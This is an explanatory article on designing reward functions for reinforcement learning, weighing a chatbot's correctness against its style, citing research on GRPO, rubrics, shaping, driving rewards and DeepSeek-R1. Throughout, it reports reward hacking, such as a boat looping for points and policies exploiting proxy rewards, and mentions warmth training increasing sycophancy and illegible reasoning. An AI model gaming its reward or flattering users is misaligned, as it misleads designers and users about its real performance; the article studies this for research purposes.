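# Writing a reward function by hand: why it is hard, and how a chatbot's correctness is weighed against its style

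## What a reward function is, and the four answers a chatbot can give

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each output of a learning system. Training changes the system so that its outputs earn higher numbers. Researchers call this reinforcement learning, and in its traditional form the environment supplies the number, as a video game supplies points. A chatbot's environment is a person with a question, and replies don't automatically receive a score, so somebody has to decide what each reply is worth and express that decision in a form a computer can apply.

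The decision is awkward even for a very small question. Suppose a user asks whether 91 is prime. It is not, because 7 times 13 is 91, but it looks prime, and a chatbot may go either way. Its reply can be right or wrong, and it can be polite or rude, which gives four cases:

- correct and polite: "No, it isn't. 91 is 7 times 13."
- correct and rude: "No, 7 times 13, as anyone could check."
- wrong and polite: "Great question! Yes, it is."
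- wrong and rude: "Yes, obviously."

A polite "I am not sure" fits none of these four answers, because it claims nothing false about 91 but doesn't answer the question. Below, correctness means whether the claims in an answer are true and answer what the user asked. Style means the answer's tone, politeness, length and layout.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning treats the chatbot as a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. For each training question, the policy samples several answers, so a likely answer may appear more than once and an unlikely one not at all. The reward function gives each sampled answer a number. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers that score above the group's average more likely and answers that score below it less likely. No user sees these answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and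 DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe them as measurements of how uncertain the model currently is about the question.

There are too many answers for a person to read and mark. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model, reports that training a first version, R1-Zero, took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers to each question. That comes to more than five million scored answers.

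The policy learns from a quantity called the advantage, which is how much better an answer scored than the other answers to the same question. In its simplest form,

A = r − m,

where r is the answer's reward and m is the mean reward of all the answers in the group. The use of the group's own average as the yardstick comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), in which Zhihong Shao and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of a second model, about as large as the policy, whose only job was to estimate how well an answer ought to do. Their method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue for dropping that division, which leaves the formula above.

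Liu and colleagues also use a very short reward function, which gives 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the policy produces each of the five replies about 91 once. The two correct replies earn 1 and the other three earn 0, so the mean is 0.4. Each correct reply therefore has an advantage of +0.6, and each of the others has −0.4. Training reinforces the rude correct answer as strongly as the polite one, and discourages "I am not sure" as strongly as "Yes, obviously."

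In GRPO with a single score per answer, every word of an answer receives the same advantage. A single answer containing both the factorization "7 times 13" and the jibe "as anyone could check" therefore makes both more likely or both less likely. The algorithm can separate them only by comparing that answer with others that contain one without the other.

The other feature is that when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are all zero and the group produces no update. Bay and Yearick give the example of a mathematics problem attempted eight times. If all eight attempts fail, there is no success to imitate, and if all eight succeed, there is no failure to move away from. For a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous, meaning that every answer gets the same score. The answers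 in a unanimous group can still differ a good deal. Under the one-line rule, four polite and four rude correct answers about 91 form a unanimous group, so training on them does not make the model less rude.

### Where the number comes from

The number can come from a rule a designer writes by hand, a rubric a grader applies, or a model that has learned to imitate people's preferences.

A hand-written rule is a program that computes a score. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek summed two of these scores with equal weight. The accuracy reward compared a mathematical answer with the known solution or ran submitted code against test cases. The format reward checked that the model had put its reasoning between the designated markers. A comparable rule for the question about 91 would look for "no" in the reply. Writing a similar program for rudeness is much harder.

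A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with a weight on each, and the grader that checks an answer against it may be a program, a person or another language model. In their survey of the subject, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, require that the criteria be explicit, organized, separable into independent units, and checkable in a way that others can reproduce. A request for one overall mark out of ten has none of this structure. The grading itself can be coarse or fine: in *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to search for sources and write long answers with citations, a judge model gives each item 0, 0.5 or 1, while Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use plain yes-or-no checks. One of the methods that Gunjal and colleagues test computes

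reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights),

with a weight of 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

Those weights can serve for a toy rubric on 91. Let "states that 91 is not prime" be essential and "is courteous" be optional. The polite correct answer earns 1.3/1.3, or 1. The rude correct answer earns 1.0/1.3, about 0.77, the polite wrong answer 0.3/1.3, about 0.23, and the rude wrong answer 0. "I am not sure" is courteous and does not state that 91 is not prime, so it also earns 0.23. This rubric gives honest doubt and a friendly falsehood the same reward, and only a further criterion would separate them. (With the courtesy item deleted, one criterion remains, and the rubric becomes the one-line rule again. Gunjal and colleagues make the same observation in general: a reward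 for verified correctness alone is the special case of a rubric with a single item.)

How much of a rubric counts as hand-written depends on who wrote it. In Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments, language models drafted 7 to 20 criteria for each question, mostly from a reference answer, and the researchers chose the four numerical weights. A reward is fully hand-specified if a designer has written down its criteria, weights and form, even if a language model does the grading.

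A reward model, by contrast, is a model trained on comparisons of answers to predict which answer people prefer, so nobody has to write down the reasons for the preference. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, describes an influential early version, in which a person looks at two short stretches of a system's behavior and picks the better one. Developers can also combine reward models with hand-written rules. When DeepSeek trained R1 itself, it kept the rules for mathematics, code and logic, and used reward models for general questions.

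### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The number is rarely what the designer cares about, whichever source supplies it. According to *Correlated Proxies* (2024), learned and hand-specified rewards are both often only proxies for the true reward that underlies the designer's intent. The proxy reward is the score that training uses, while what the designer wants may never be written down.

Writing a reward function is hard even for questions with a checkable answer, such as whether 91 is prime. The reply "No, because 91 is even" gives the right verdict for a false reason, and a program that checks only the verdict gives it full marks. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) note the same gap in real training in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Rewards for mathematics typically do not verify the intermediate steps and can misread the final answer, and rewards for code rely on tests that are never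 complete.

Reward hacking happens when training raises the proxy reward while what the designer wants gets worse or stays the same. Suppose a designer adds a point for friendly phrases because good answers often contain them. The policy learns to open every reply with "Great question!", which raises the average score but not the share of correct answers. This requires no intention to cheat, because the algorithm only makes high-scoring answers more likely.

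Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. If the policy may be any rule that assigns probabilities to actions, this condition can hold only when the proxy or the true reward is constant. A constant proxy gives every answer an advantage of zero, so any proxy that is useful for training can, in principle, be hacked. The theorem is about what is possible across all policies, though, and does not predict that a given training run will go wrong.

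DeepSeek did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen that a model could learn to exploit them during large-scale training. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

### One number for each of the five answers

A reward function must return a number for every answer, so its designer has to compare rudeness with error, even if they would rather not. Almost anyone would rank the polite correct answer highest and the rude wrong answer lowest. The rude correct answer, the polite wrong answer and "I am not sure" fall in between, and there are six ways to order them.

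Gunjal and colleagues hold that factual correctness must outweigh qualities such as stylistic clarity, which would place the rude correct answer above the polite wrong one. Many designers would agree, and would add that "I am not sure" is better than a confident falsehood. It is less obvious whether "I am not sure" should also beat the rude correct answer. A programmer who needs the factors of 91 loses little if the answer is rude, but the designer of a homework helper for nervous ten-year-olds might well prefer a gentle non-answer to a rude answer that makes the child end the session. The designer can't avoid this choice by giving the two answers equal scores, because that treats them as equally good.

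Even after ranking the answers, the designer still has to choose their scores carefully, because the advantage depends on the distances between them. The table shows two invented sets of scores that rank the five answers in the same order, and the resulting advantages when each answer appears once in the group. Neither set is a recommendation.

| Answer | Score, first set | Advantage | Score, second set | Advantage |
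|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and polite | 1.0 | +0.50 | 1.0 | +0.68 |
| Correct and rude | 0.9 | +0.40 | 0.3 | −0.02 |
| "I am not sure" | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.2 | −0.12 |
| Wrong and polite | 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.1 | −0.22 |
| Wrong and rude | 0.0 | −0.50 | 0.0 | −0.32 |

Both sets rank the rude correct answer second, but training makes it more likely under the first set and slightly less likely under the second. Adding a fixed amount to all five scores would change nothing, because the mean would rise by the same amount. The designer is therefore really choosing the four gaps between the scores of neighboring answers.

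Middling scores need particular care because their effect depends on what else the policy tends to produce. Shang and colleagues analyze a simplified policy that holds an internal number for each answer, called a logit, and computes the probabilities from the logits. If the answers share no features, the push that training gives an answer's logit equals the answer's probability times its advantage, which is now its score minus the policy's expected reward. Suppose a policy says "I am not sure" 60% of the time, gives the polite wrong answer 35% of the time and gives the polite correct answer 5% of the time. Under the first set of scores, its expected reward is 0.385. The push on "I am not sure" is 0.60 × 0.115, or about 0.07, and the push on the polite correct answer is 0.05 × 0.615, or about 0.03. Although "I am not sure" scores half as much as the polite correct answer, its logit rises more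 than twice as fast.

Shang and colleagues prove that this attraction to mediocre outputs can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. Their proof assumes a single question and exact gradients. In their experiments with verifiable rewards, however, giving credit for partly correct outputs also hurt training when the initial policy was noticeably more likely to produce them than fully correct ones. One remedy that follows from their analysis is to score the mediocre output below its true worth. If "I am not sure" earns 0.1 instead of 0.5 in the example, the expected reward falls to 0.145 and the polite correct answer is the only one of the three whose logit rises. But "Great question! Yes, it is" also earns 0.1, so on a question that the policy cannot answer, "I am not sure" would earn no more than a confident false answer.

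## Why reward functions for real tasks come out wrong

A designer can read all five replies about 91 and score them one at a time. Real tasks have far too many possible outputs for that, so the designer writes a general rule, which must also score outputs that nobody has seen. The clearest failures of such rules come from games, robots and simulated cars, where anyone watching can tell that something has gone wrong. These failures have several causes, and a single reward function can fail for more than one reason.

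### Missing criteria and stand-ins

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats, and most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the others. However, the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a policy that researchers trained on the game's score, assuming that a high score would reflect finishing the race. The policy found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

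The researchers' assumption was reasonable for the behavior they had in mind. A person trying to finish the race passes the targets on the way, so score and progress tend to rise together among human players. Training led the policy to behavior that no racer would produce, where a higher score no longer meant more progress. A bonus for finishing would have fixed the reward only if it exceeded everything the boat could collect in the lagoon in the same time.

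A reward function can sometimes leave things out without doing harm. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the reward gives a point each for the attic and bedroom and ignores the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with no element of chance, a plan that earns more points never leaves the owner worse off. But if the reward covers only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. Giving equal points for all three rooms is also safe when they are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It is unsafe when the kitchen is worth 3, because cleaning the attic and bedroom then earns two points for 2.5 of real value, while cleaning the kitchen earns one point for 3. Roughly, the omitted details must together matter less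 than any single detail that remains. So a designer could leave courtesy out of a chatbot's reward only if courtesy and everything else omitted together mattered less than correctness.

Even a criterion that the designer remembers has to be measured somehow, and the obvious measure may be a poor stand-in. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of scoring a self-driving taxi's progress. The natural measure is the fraction of the route that the car covers at each step, which adds up to 1 over a completed trip. A taxi service that always stops exactly halfway would average 0.5, and so would one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels. Most of a trip's value comes from arriving, but this measure credits every kilometer equally.

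### Situations the designer did not have in mind

The CoastRunners reward failed in the same game the researchers used to train the policy. A reward can also work everywhere its designer tries it and fail somewhere else. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects it to meet grass and dirt paths, and her reward produces the behavior she wants on both. Then the robot comes to a field of lava. Alice never thought about lava, so whatever number her reward gives it is an accident, and the robot may drive straight in.

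Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, and should interpret that evidence in light of the situations for which she wrote it. In their model, a route's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. If the designer's true weights are w*, the probability that she writes down the weights w for a training environment M is

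P(w | w*, M) ∝ exp(β × true reward, on average, of the behavior that w produces in M).

The number β expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards. Given the weights she wrote, the robot uses Bayes' rule to compute how likely each possible set of true weights is, favoring those under which the resulting behavior in M would have been good. No route in Alice's training environment crosses lava, so every possible weight on lava fits her reward equally well. The robot's belief about lava therefore doesn't change, while its beliefs about grass and dirt become more certain.

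That uncertainty helps only if the robot accounts for it when planning. Suppose the robot thinks a lava square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximizes its average reward treats lava as harmless and takes the shortcut across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample plausible reward weights and plan for the worst of them, so it treats lava as worth −10 and goes around.

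The researchers tested the idea on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In the harder version, the designer had no lava detector. The robot saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers, and the researchers built the reward from examples of target, dirt and grass, worth +1, +0.1 and −0.2. The cautious robot touched lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. Both did worse when the reward relied on a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook a lava square for the target.

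A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. Their method also has to solve a planning problem explicitly, and it assumes that some weighted sum of the features comes close to what the designer wants. Both conditions are hard to meet for a chatbot, but the underlying idea carries over more easily than the algorithm. Suppose a designer tests a bonus for cheerfulness on arithmetic questions, where it works well, and a user later asks for help wording a death notice. The bonus would then favor an answer that opens with "Great question!" because it was evidence of how the designer wanted arithmetic answered and gave little evidence of how to respond to grief. A designer who records the questions they had in mind can at least tell when the reward is being used on other kinds of questions.

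### Hints toward a goal the policy rarely reaches

Sometimes the designer can measure exactly what they want, but the policy almost never achieves it. Most of the value of a drive comes from reaching the destination, and a chatbot that gets a problem wrong in all eight attempts learns nothing from them. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for behavior that seems to lead toward the goal, which is called reward shaping.

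Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, show how a simple reward meant as a hint can go wrong. A robot on a grid should reach a goal square, and the designer gives it one point for every move toward the goal and nothing for other moves. The robot can keep stepping away and back, earning a point each time it returns. Its total grows for as long as it does this, so the policy that earns the most points never reaches the goal.

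Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids the problem. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can express how promising the state looks. The hint for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Let γ be 1, and let the potential be minus the distance to the goal. A move toward the goal now earns +1 and a move away earns −1, so stepping back and forth earns nothing. A robot that starts three squares away collects exactly 3 points of hints by the time it arrives, however much it wanders. This holds for any potential, because in the sum over a whole route every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

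total of the hints = Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

If the end of every route has the same potential, the hints' total depends only on where the robot started, which the policy does not control. The hints can make learning faster, but they can't make a worse policy rank above a better one. Ng and colleagues proved that such hints preserve the optimal policy, and that any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

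In practice the gain in speed can be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports only marginal gains on a humanoid robot, though the potential-based hints were much less affected by changes of scale than ordinary ones.

For a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, the formula lets the designer add almost nothing useful to the reward. The first state is the question, and the last is the end of the exchange, whose potential the designer has fixed at, say, zero. The hints then add up to −Φ(question) for every answer to that question, and this constant disappears when the training algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward. Treating each word as a separate move doesn't help, because the potentials in between still cancel and leave the same total. The designer could give finished answers different potentials, but that would amount to giving some answers a bonus.

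A style term therefore changes which answers are optimal, so it is not a harmless hint. If the reward is for correctness alone, the polite and the rude correct answers about 91 are both optimal. With a courtesy bonus of 0.01, only the polite correct answer is optimal. A bonus of 1.2 also ranks the polite wrong answer, which scores 1.2, above the rude correct one, which scores 1. The designer may well want the polite correct answer to be the only optimal one, but then courtesy is part of the goal, and the size of the bonus needs its own justification.

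Published driving rewards often mix these hints, known as shaping, with the true reward. Of 19 papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 clearly included shaping, such as rewards for staying near the center of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 papers closely, and none separated its shaping from its true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. Only two acknowledged using shaping.

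Knox and colleagues distinguish such hints from costs that people care about, such as fuel. A policy may sacrifice some of another goal to save fuel, but if the fuel cost is weighted correctly, the overall result is better. People don't value lane-centering for itself, so a policy can earn more reward for it while driving worse. The same distinction applies to style. Users may want courtesy for itself, but a bonus for long answers is only a hint, given because thorough answers tend to be long.

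### Exchange rates in published driving rewards

A reward function may include the right criteria and still weight them in a way that nobody would accept. Knox and colleagues looked for this problem in the 19 papers, which included every paper on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving they had found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They chose ten for full analysis and wrote to the authors for missing details, since only one of the ten had described its task thoroughly. For nine of the ten reward functions, they could compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave a higher total reward to the car that crashed.

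The reward from CARLA, a driving simulator, is an extreme case. Knox and colleagues report that the car earns 1 point per meter of progress and loses 0.00002 points for total collision damage, so wrecking the car lowers the reward only as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimeter of progress. Smaller terms cover speed and leaving the lane. On a one-kilometer route, a car that crashes halfway earns about 501 points, compared with 0 for staying parked.

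The right order is not enough either. Knox's slides give the example of a reward of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The order is sensible, but a policy that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats staying parked. To find where a reward draws the line, Knox and colleagues compute its indifference point, the success probability p at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

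G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the total reward of a trip.

One of the two rewards that ranked the crash last came from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections. It subtracts 0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the far side. Knox and colleagues assume a path of about 20 meters, a successful crossing of 4 seconds and a time limit of 20 seconds. The totals are then:

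- success: 20 steps cost 0.2, and arrival adds 1, giving 0.8
- parked: 100 steps cost 1, giving −1
- crash halfway: 10 steps cost 0.1, and the collision costs 10, giving −10.1

Solving for p gives (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. At that rate, the car completes about 5.06 trips for each crash. Adding the half-trip that ends in the crash gives 5.56 trips, or 0.11 kilometers. Driving therefore earns more reward on average than staying parked, even if the car crashes every 120 meters.

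The other reward, from a system called LeTS-Drive, has a collision penalty that grows with the square of the speed. It breaks even at 1.02 kilometers per collision. (The paper prints a crash total of −515.71, which does not give this result. Its own penalty formula gives about −2,342, which does.)

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Success | Break-even distance per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
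| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | none: the crash beats staying parked |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| LeTS-Drive | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 1.02 km |

Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17 crash, which works out to roughly once every 2,000 kilometers. A car that crashes 2,000 times as often would still be acceptable under the LeTS-Drive reward, the strictest of the nine. The intersection reward's collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 before a car had to drive as safely as the drunk teenagers.

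These figures depend on assumed speeds and path lengths. Also, one of the seven reward functions that favored the crash was for a racing video game, which shouldn't be judged by road safety. Knox and colleagues expect the overall pattern to hold under other reasonable assumptions, which seems likely given the size of the gaps.

One practical argument for small crash penalties is that a beginner crashes constantly. Under a penalty of 180,000, it may correctly learn not to drive, and so never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward should not depend on how skilled the current policy is. A designer can fix the final penalty first, start training with a smaller one, and raise it to the final value as the policy improves. The argument also applies to chatbots, because a chatbot penalized heavily for wrong answers may learn to keep saying "I am not sure" instead of trying to answer.

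Trial and error helps explain the results for the driving rewards. All eight author teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used it. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, and adjusted the weights or the criteria until the policy's behavior satisfied them. The practice extends beyond driving. In a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts that Knox reports in his slides, 92% had designed their latest reward this way. Designers who work this way learn whether one algorithm, trained for a certain time, produces acceptable behavior, but they never have to decide how many collisions a completed trip is worth. Experiments have shown that the resulting reward can work poorly under other training conditions.

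That question is hard to answer because the criteria come in different units. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything to money, and note that governments already do so for some risks to life. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Overlapping criteria can also distort the rates. If one term penalizes collisions and another penalizes repair costs, the reward counts damage to the car twice. Similarly, a chatbot's reward with terms for both "courteous" and "friendly" would count the same politeness twice.

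### A limit on simplified rewards

Each of these faults has a possible repair, so a careful designer might still hope to write a reward that is simpler than what they want but safe to maximize. Skalse and colleagues asked when this is possible. Write J₁(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns under one reward function, and J₂(π) for its average under another. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

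J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The two reward functions are unhackable if no such pair exists. One function may still rank two policies as equal while the other ranks one higher.

The two invented sets of scores for the replies about 91 are hackable with respect to each other, even though they rank the five replies identically. A policy that always gives the rude correct answer averages 0.9 under the first set and 0.3 under the second. A policy that gives the polite correct answer half the time and the rude wrong answer half the time averages 0.5 under both. A designer who wants what the first set rewards but trains on the second could therefore see the reward rise as the share of correct answers falls from all to half.

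Skalse and colleagues allow one exception to the result already mentioned, that two rewards are unhackable across all policies only if one of them is constant. The two rewards may also rank all policies alike. This condition is strict because a policy's average reward is a sum of the rewards for each thing it does, weighted by how often it does it. For a single question, ranking all policies alike means that one set of scores is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus or minus a constant. The gaps between neighboring answers' scores must therefore be in exactly the same proportions under both rewards, so a proxy that meets this condition is the true reward in different units.

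Restricting the policies can help only if the restriction is severe. The result still holds if the designer considers only nearly optimal policies, or only those that almost always choose the same action, because a continuous range of policies remains. With a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues found that every reward has a non-constant, unhackable partner that ranks the policies at least slightly differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this claim slightly by adding that the policies must not all lie on one line when each is plotted by how often it takes each action. If a chatbot had only two possible answers, for example, all its policies would lie on such a line, and any two rewards that favored different answers would disagree about every pair of distinct policies. Even on a finite list, Skalse and colleagues do not guarantee that a reward has a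 simplification in their strict sense, which is a second reward that treats some policies as equal where the original separates them and changes nothing else.

The cleaning robot's proxy was safe only because the robot had a finite set of options, the eight ways to clean or not clean three rooms. The proxy fails if the robot can choose between options at random. A robot that always cleans just the attic earns 1 point for 1 unit of real value, while a robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time, earns only 0.5 points for 1.5 units. Chatbots sample their answers during training, so their proxies can fail in the same way.

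For a practical designer, the theorem is a weaker warning than it may appear. The definition counts any reversal between two policies, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to pass through them. Under both sets of scores for 91, the best policy is to always give the polite correct answer, so a training run that reached the optimum would learn the same behavior with either. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and *Correlated Proxies* rejects it as clearly too restrictive. Training on hand-made proxies also doesn't always lead to reward hacking; it did in five of nine settings in an experimental study by Pan and colleagues that Skalse and colleagues cite.

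The theorem does rule out a general guarantee. A designer cannot make a proxy safe just by keeping the important criteria and dropping the details, or by putting the answers in the right order. Safety has to come from something else, such as limiting which policies training can reach or how strongly it optimizes the reward. Skalse and colleagues also recommend validating a policy trained on a learned reward before deployment. The same reasoning applies to a hand-written reward, so validating the chatbot means reading its answers as well as checking its score.

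## What happens when only correctness or only style is trained

A designer who would rather not weigh correctness against style can score only one of them and hope that the other stays as it was. Whether it does depends partly on the policy's existing habits. Suppose a policy, asked whether 91 is prime, gives the polite correct answer 30% of the time, the rude correct answer 40%, the polite wrong answer 25% and the rude wrong answer 5%. It is correct 70% of the time and polite 55% of the time. Suppose also that training only removes the answers that earn no reward and keeps the rest in their old proportions. The results are then:

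- reward for politeness alone: 30/55, or 55%, of the remaining answers are correct, down from 70%
- reward for correctness alone: 30/70, or 43%, of the remaining answers are polite, down from 55%

Training on either reward lowers the quality that the reward leaves out, even though neither reward penalizes that quality, because this policy's polite answers are wrong more often than its rude ones. If its polite and rude answers were equally likely to be correct, training on one quality would not lower the other. The percentages are invented, and real training also changes parameters that all answers share, so only experiments can show what happens to an actual chatbot.

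### Correctness alone: DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero, which DeepSeek presented in January 2025, was trained almost purely for correctness. Its reward consisted only of the accuracy and format scores. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company deliberately limited its demands to this format to watch the model's reasoning develop without steering the content. DeepSeek also skipped the usual first step, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

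The training raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the underlying model, which had learned mostly from text in those two languages. A response that switched to Chinese halfway through and reached the right number received the same reward as a correct one written entirely in English. Since every word of a response receives the same advantage, training reinforced the switch along with the solution.

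R1-Zero was also weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek then built R1 in four stages, and the scores after each stage show how correctness and style changed. The first stage produced Dev1, which learned from a few thousand readable, conversational examples. Reinforcement learning on reasoning then produced Dev2, imitation of a larger and more varied set of answers produced Dev3, and a final round of reinforcement learning that included people's preferences produced R1.

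| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Answers a judge model prefers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| American mathematics competition (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics competition (CNMO 2024) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
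| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |

Training on the readable examples doubled the AlpacaEval score but lowered the AIME score by 19 points. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of examples. Later training reversed it, but R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese math competition and on science questions. Too much changed between the two models to attribute those lower scores to any one step.

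R1-Zero started from raw pretraining and had never learned to behave like a chatbot, so the first column does not show that training for correctness damaged its style. DeepSeek-V3, which the company made from the same base with ordinary chat training, scored 70.0 on AlpacaEval. R1-Zero shows that good style does not appear by itself when the reward does not measure it. DeepSeek tested on a smaller scale whether such a reward can degrade good style that a model already has.

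### The language-consistency reward and its cost

To stop the mixing of languages, DeepSeek added a term to R1's reward:

language reward = (words in the target language) / (all words),

counted over the chain of thought. If a question calls for English and 300 of the 400 words of reasoning are English, the term is 0.75. DeepSeek added it directly to the rest of the reward. With 1 point for a correct answer, and leaving the format term aside, this response earns 1.75 if it is right, while a wrong response entirely in English earns 1. The language term can never exceed 1, so a wrong answer can at most draw level with a right one, and only if the right one contains no English at all. When every response in a group is correct, the language term can still separate them, whereas a reward for correctness alone would produce no update.

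DeepSeek measured the term's effect by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model had already learned from the readable examples. Its language consistency held steady with the term but got steadily worse during training without it, so here a reward for correctness did erode a habit the model had. Mathematics scores were comparable in the two runs, and coding scores were slightly lower with the term. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read. The comparison is weak evidence of how much the term affected R1's own scores, because R1 is nearly a hundred times larger.

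The term is also a proxy, like the ones that go wrong in driving rewards. It counts words, so a string of random English words gets the maximum score.

### Whether answer-only rewards still harm readability

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a later study of 14 models, found that the chains of thought of R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often contained nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, while Anthropic's Claude models wrote more legible reasoning. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ still wrote coherent final answers.

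The R1 result calls for some caution. *r1 cot illegibility revisited* describes a rerun of the study's code on R1 that had difficulty reproducing the original result, and a commenter there reports similar difficulty.

If the strange text helped models reach correct answers, removing it would lower their accuracy, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought*, a summary by the study's author, reports that accuracy dropped heavily when a model had only the legible parts of its reasoning. Reasoning also became less legible on harder questions. But across many responses to the same question, the illegible ones were not noticeably better or worse. The author thinks reinforcement learning probably does produce illegible reasoning that carries meaning, but that it may not work much better than legible reasoning. If so, a designer could require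 readable reasoning with little loss in performance, which would fit the small loss that DeepSeek saw. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* offers similar evidence. It cites odd recurring words, such as "marinade" and "vantage," in the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3, but in its own experiments the strange text usually came with a short legible passage that solved the problem.

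Researchers also disagree about what counts as legible. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) criticizes earlier work for defining legibility inconsistently. Some researchers had an AI judge estimate whether a person could follow the text, and others asked people directly. A chain of thought may also be clear sentence by sentence but skip a step that only a strong model could fill in. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* therefore applies a stricter test by checking whether a verifier who sees only the reasoning can reach one unambiguous answer. As its title states, rewarding the final answer does not guarantee this.

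Answer-only rewards still seem to harm readability in some models, mainly in the part of the response that the reward does not check and many users never read. These studies are about readability, so they do not show that a chatbot rewarded only for being right about 91 would become rude.

### Style alone: five models trained to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested the opposite case in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026). They define warmth as the degree to which a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions, and so to see it as trustworthy, friendly and sociable. They expected training for warmth to make models less accurate, because people who want to seem warm often soften hard truths or avoid contradicting someone, and models learn from what people write.

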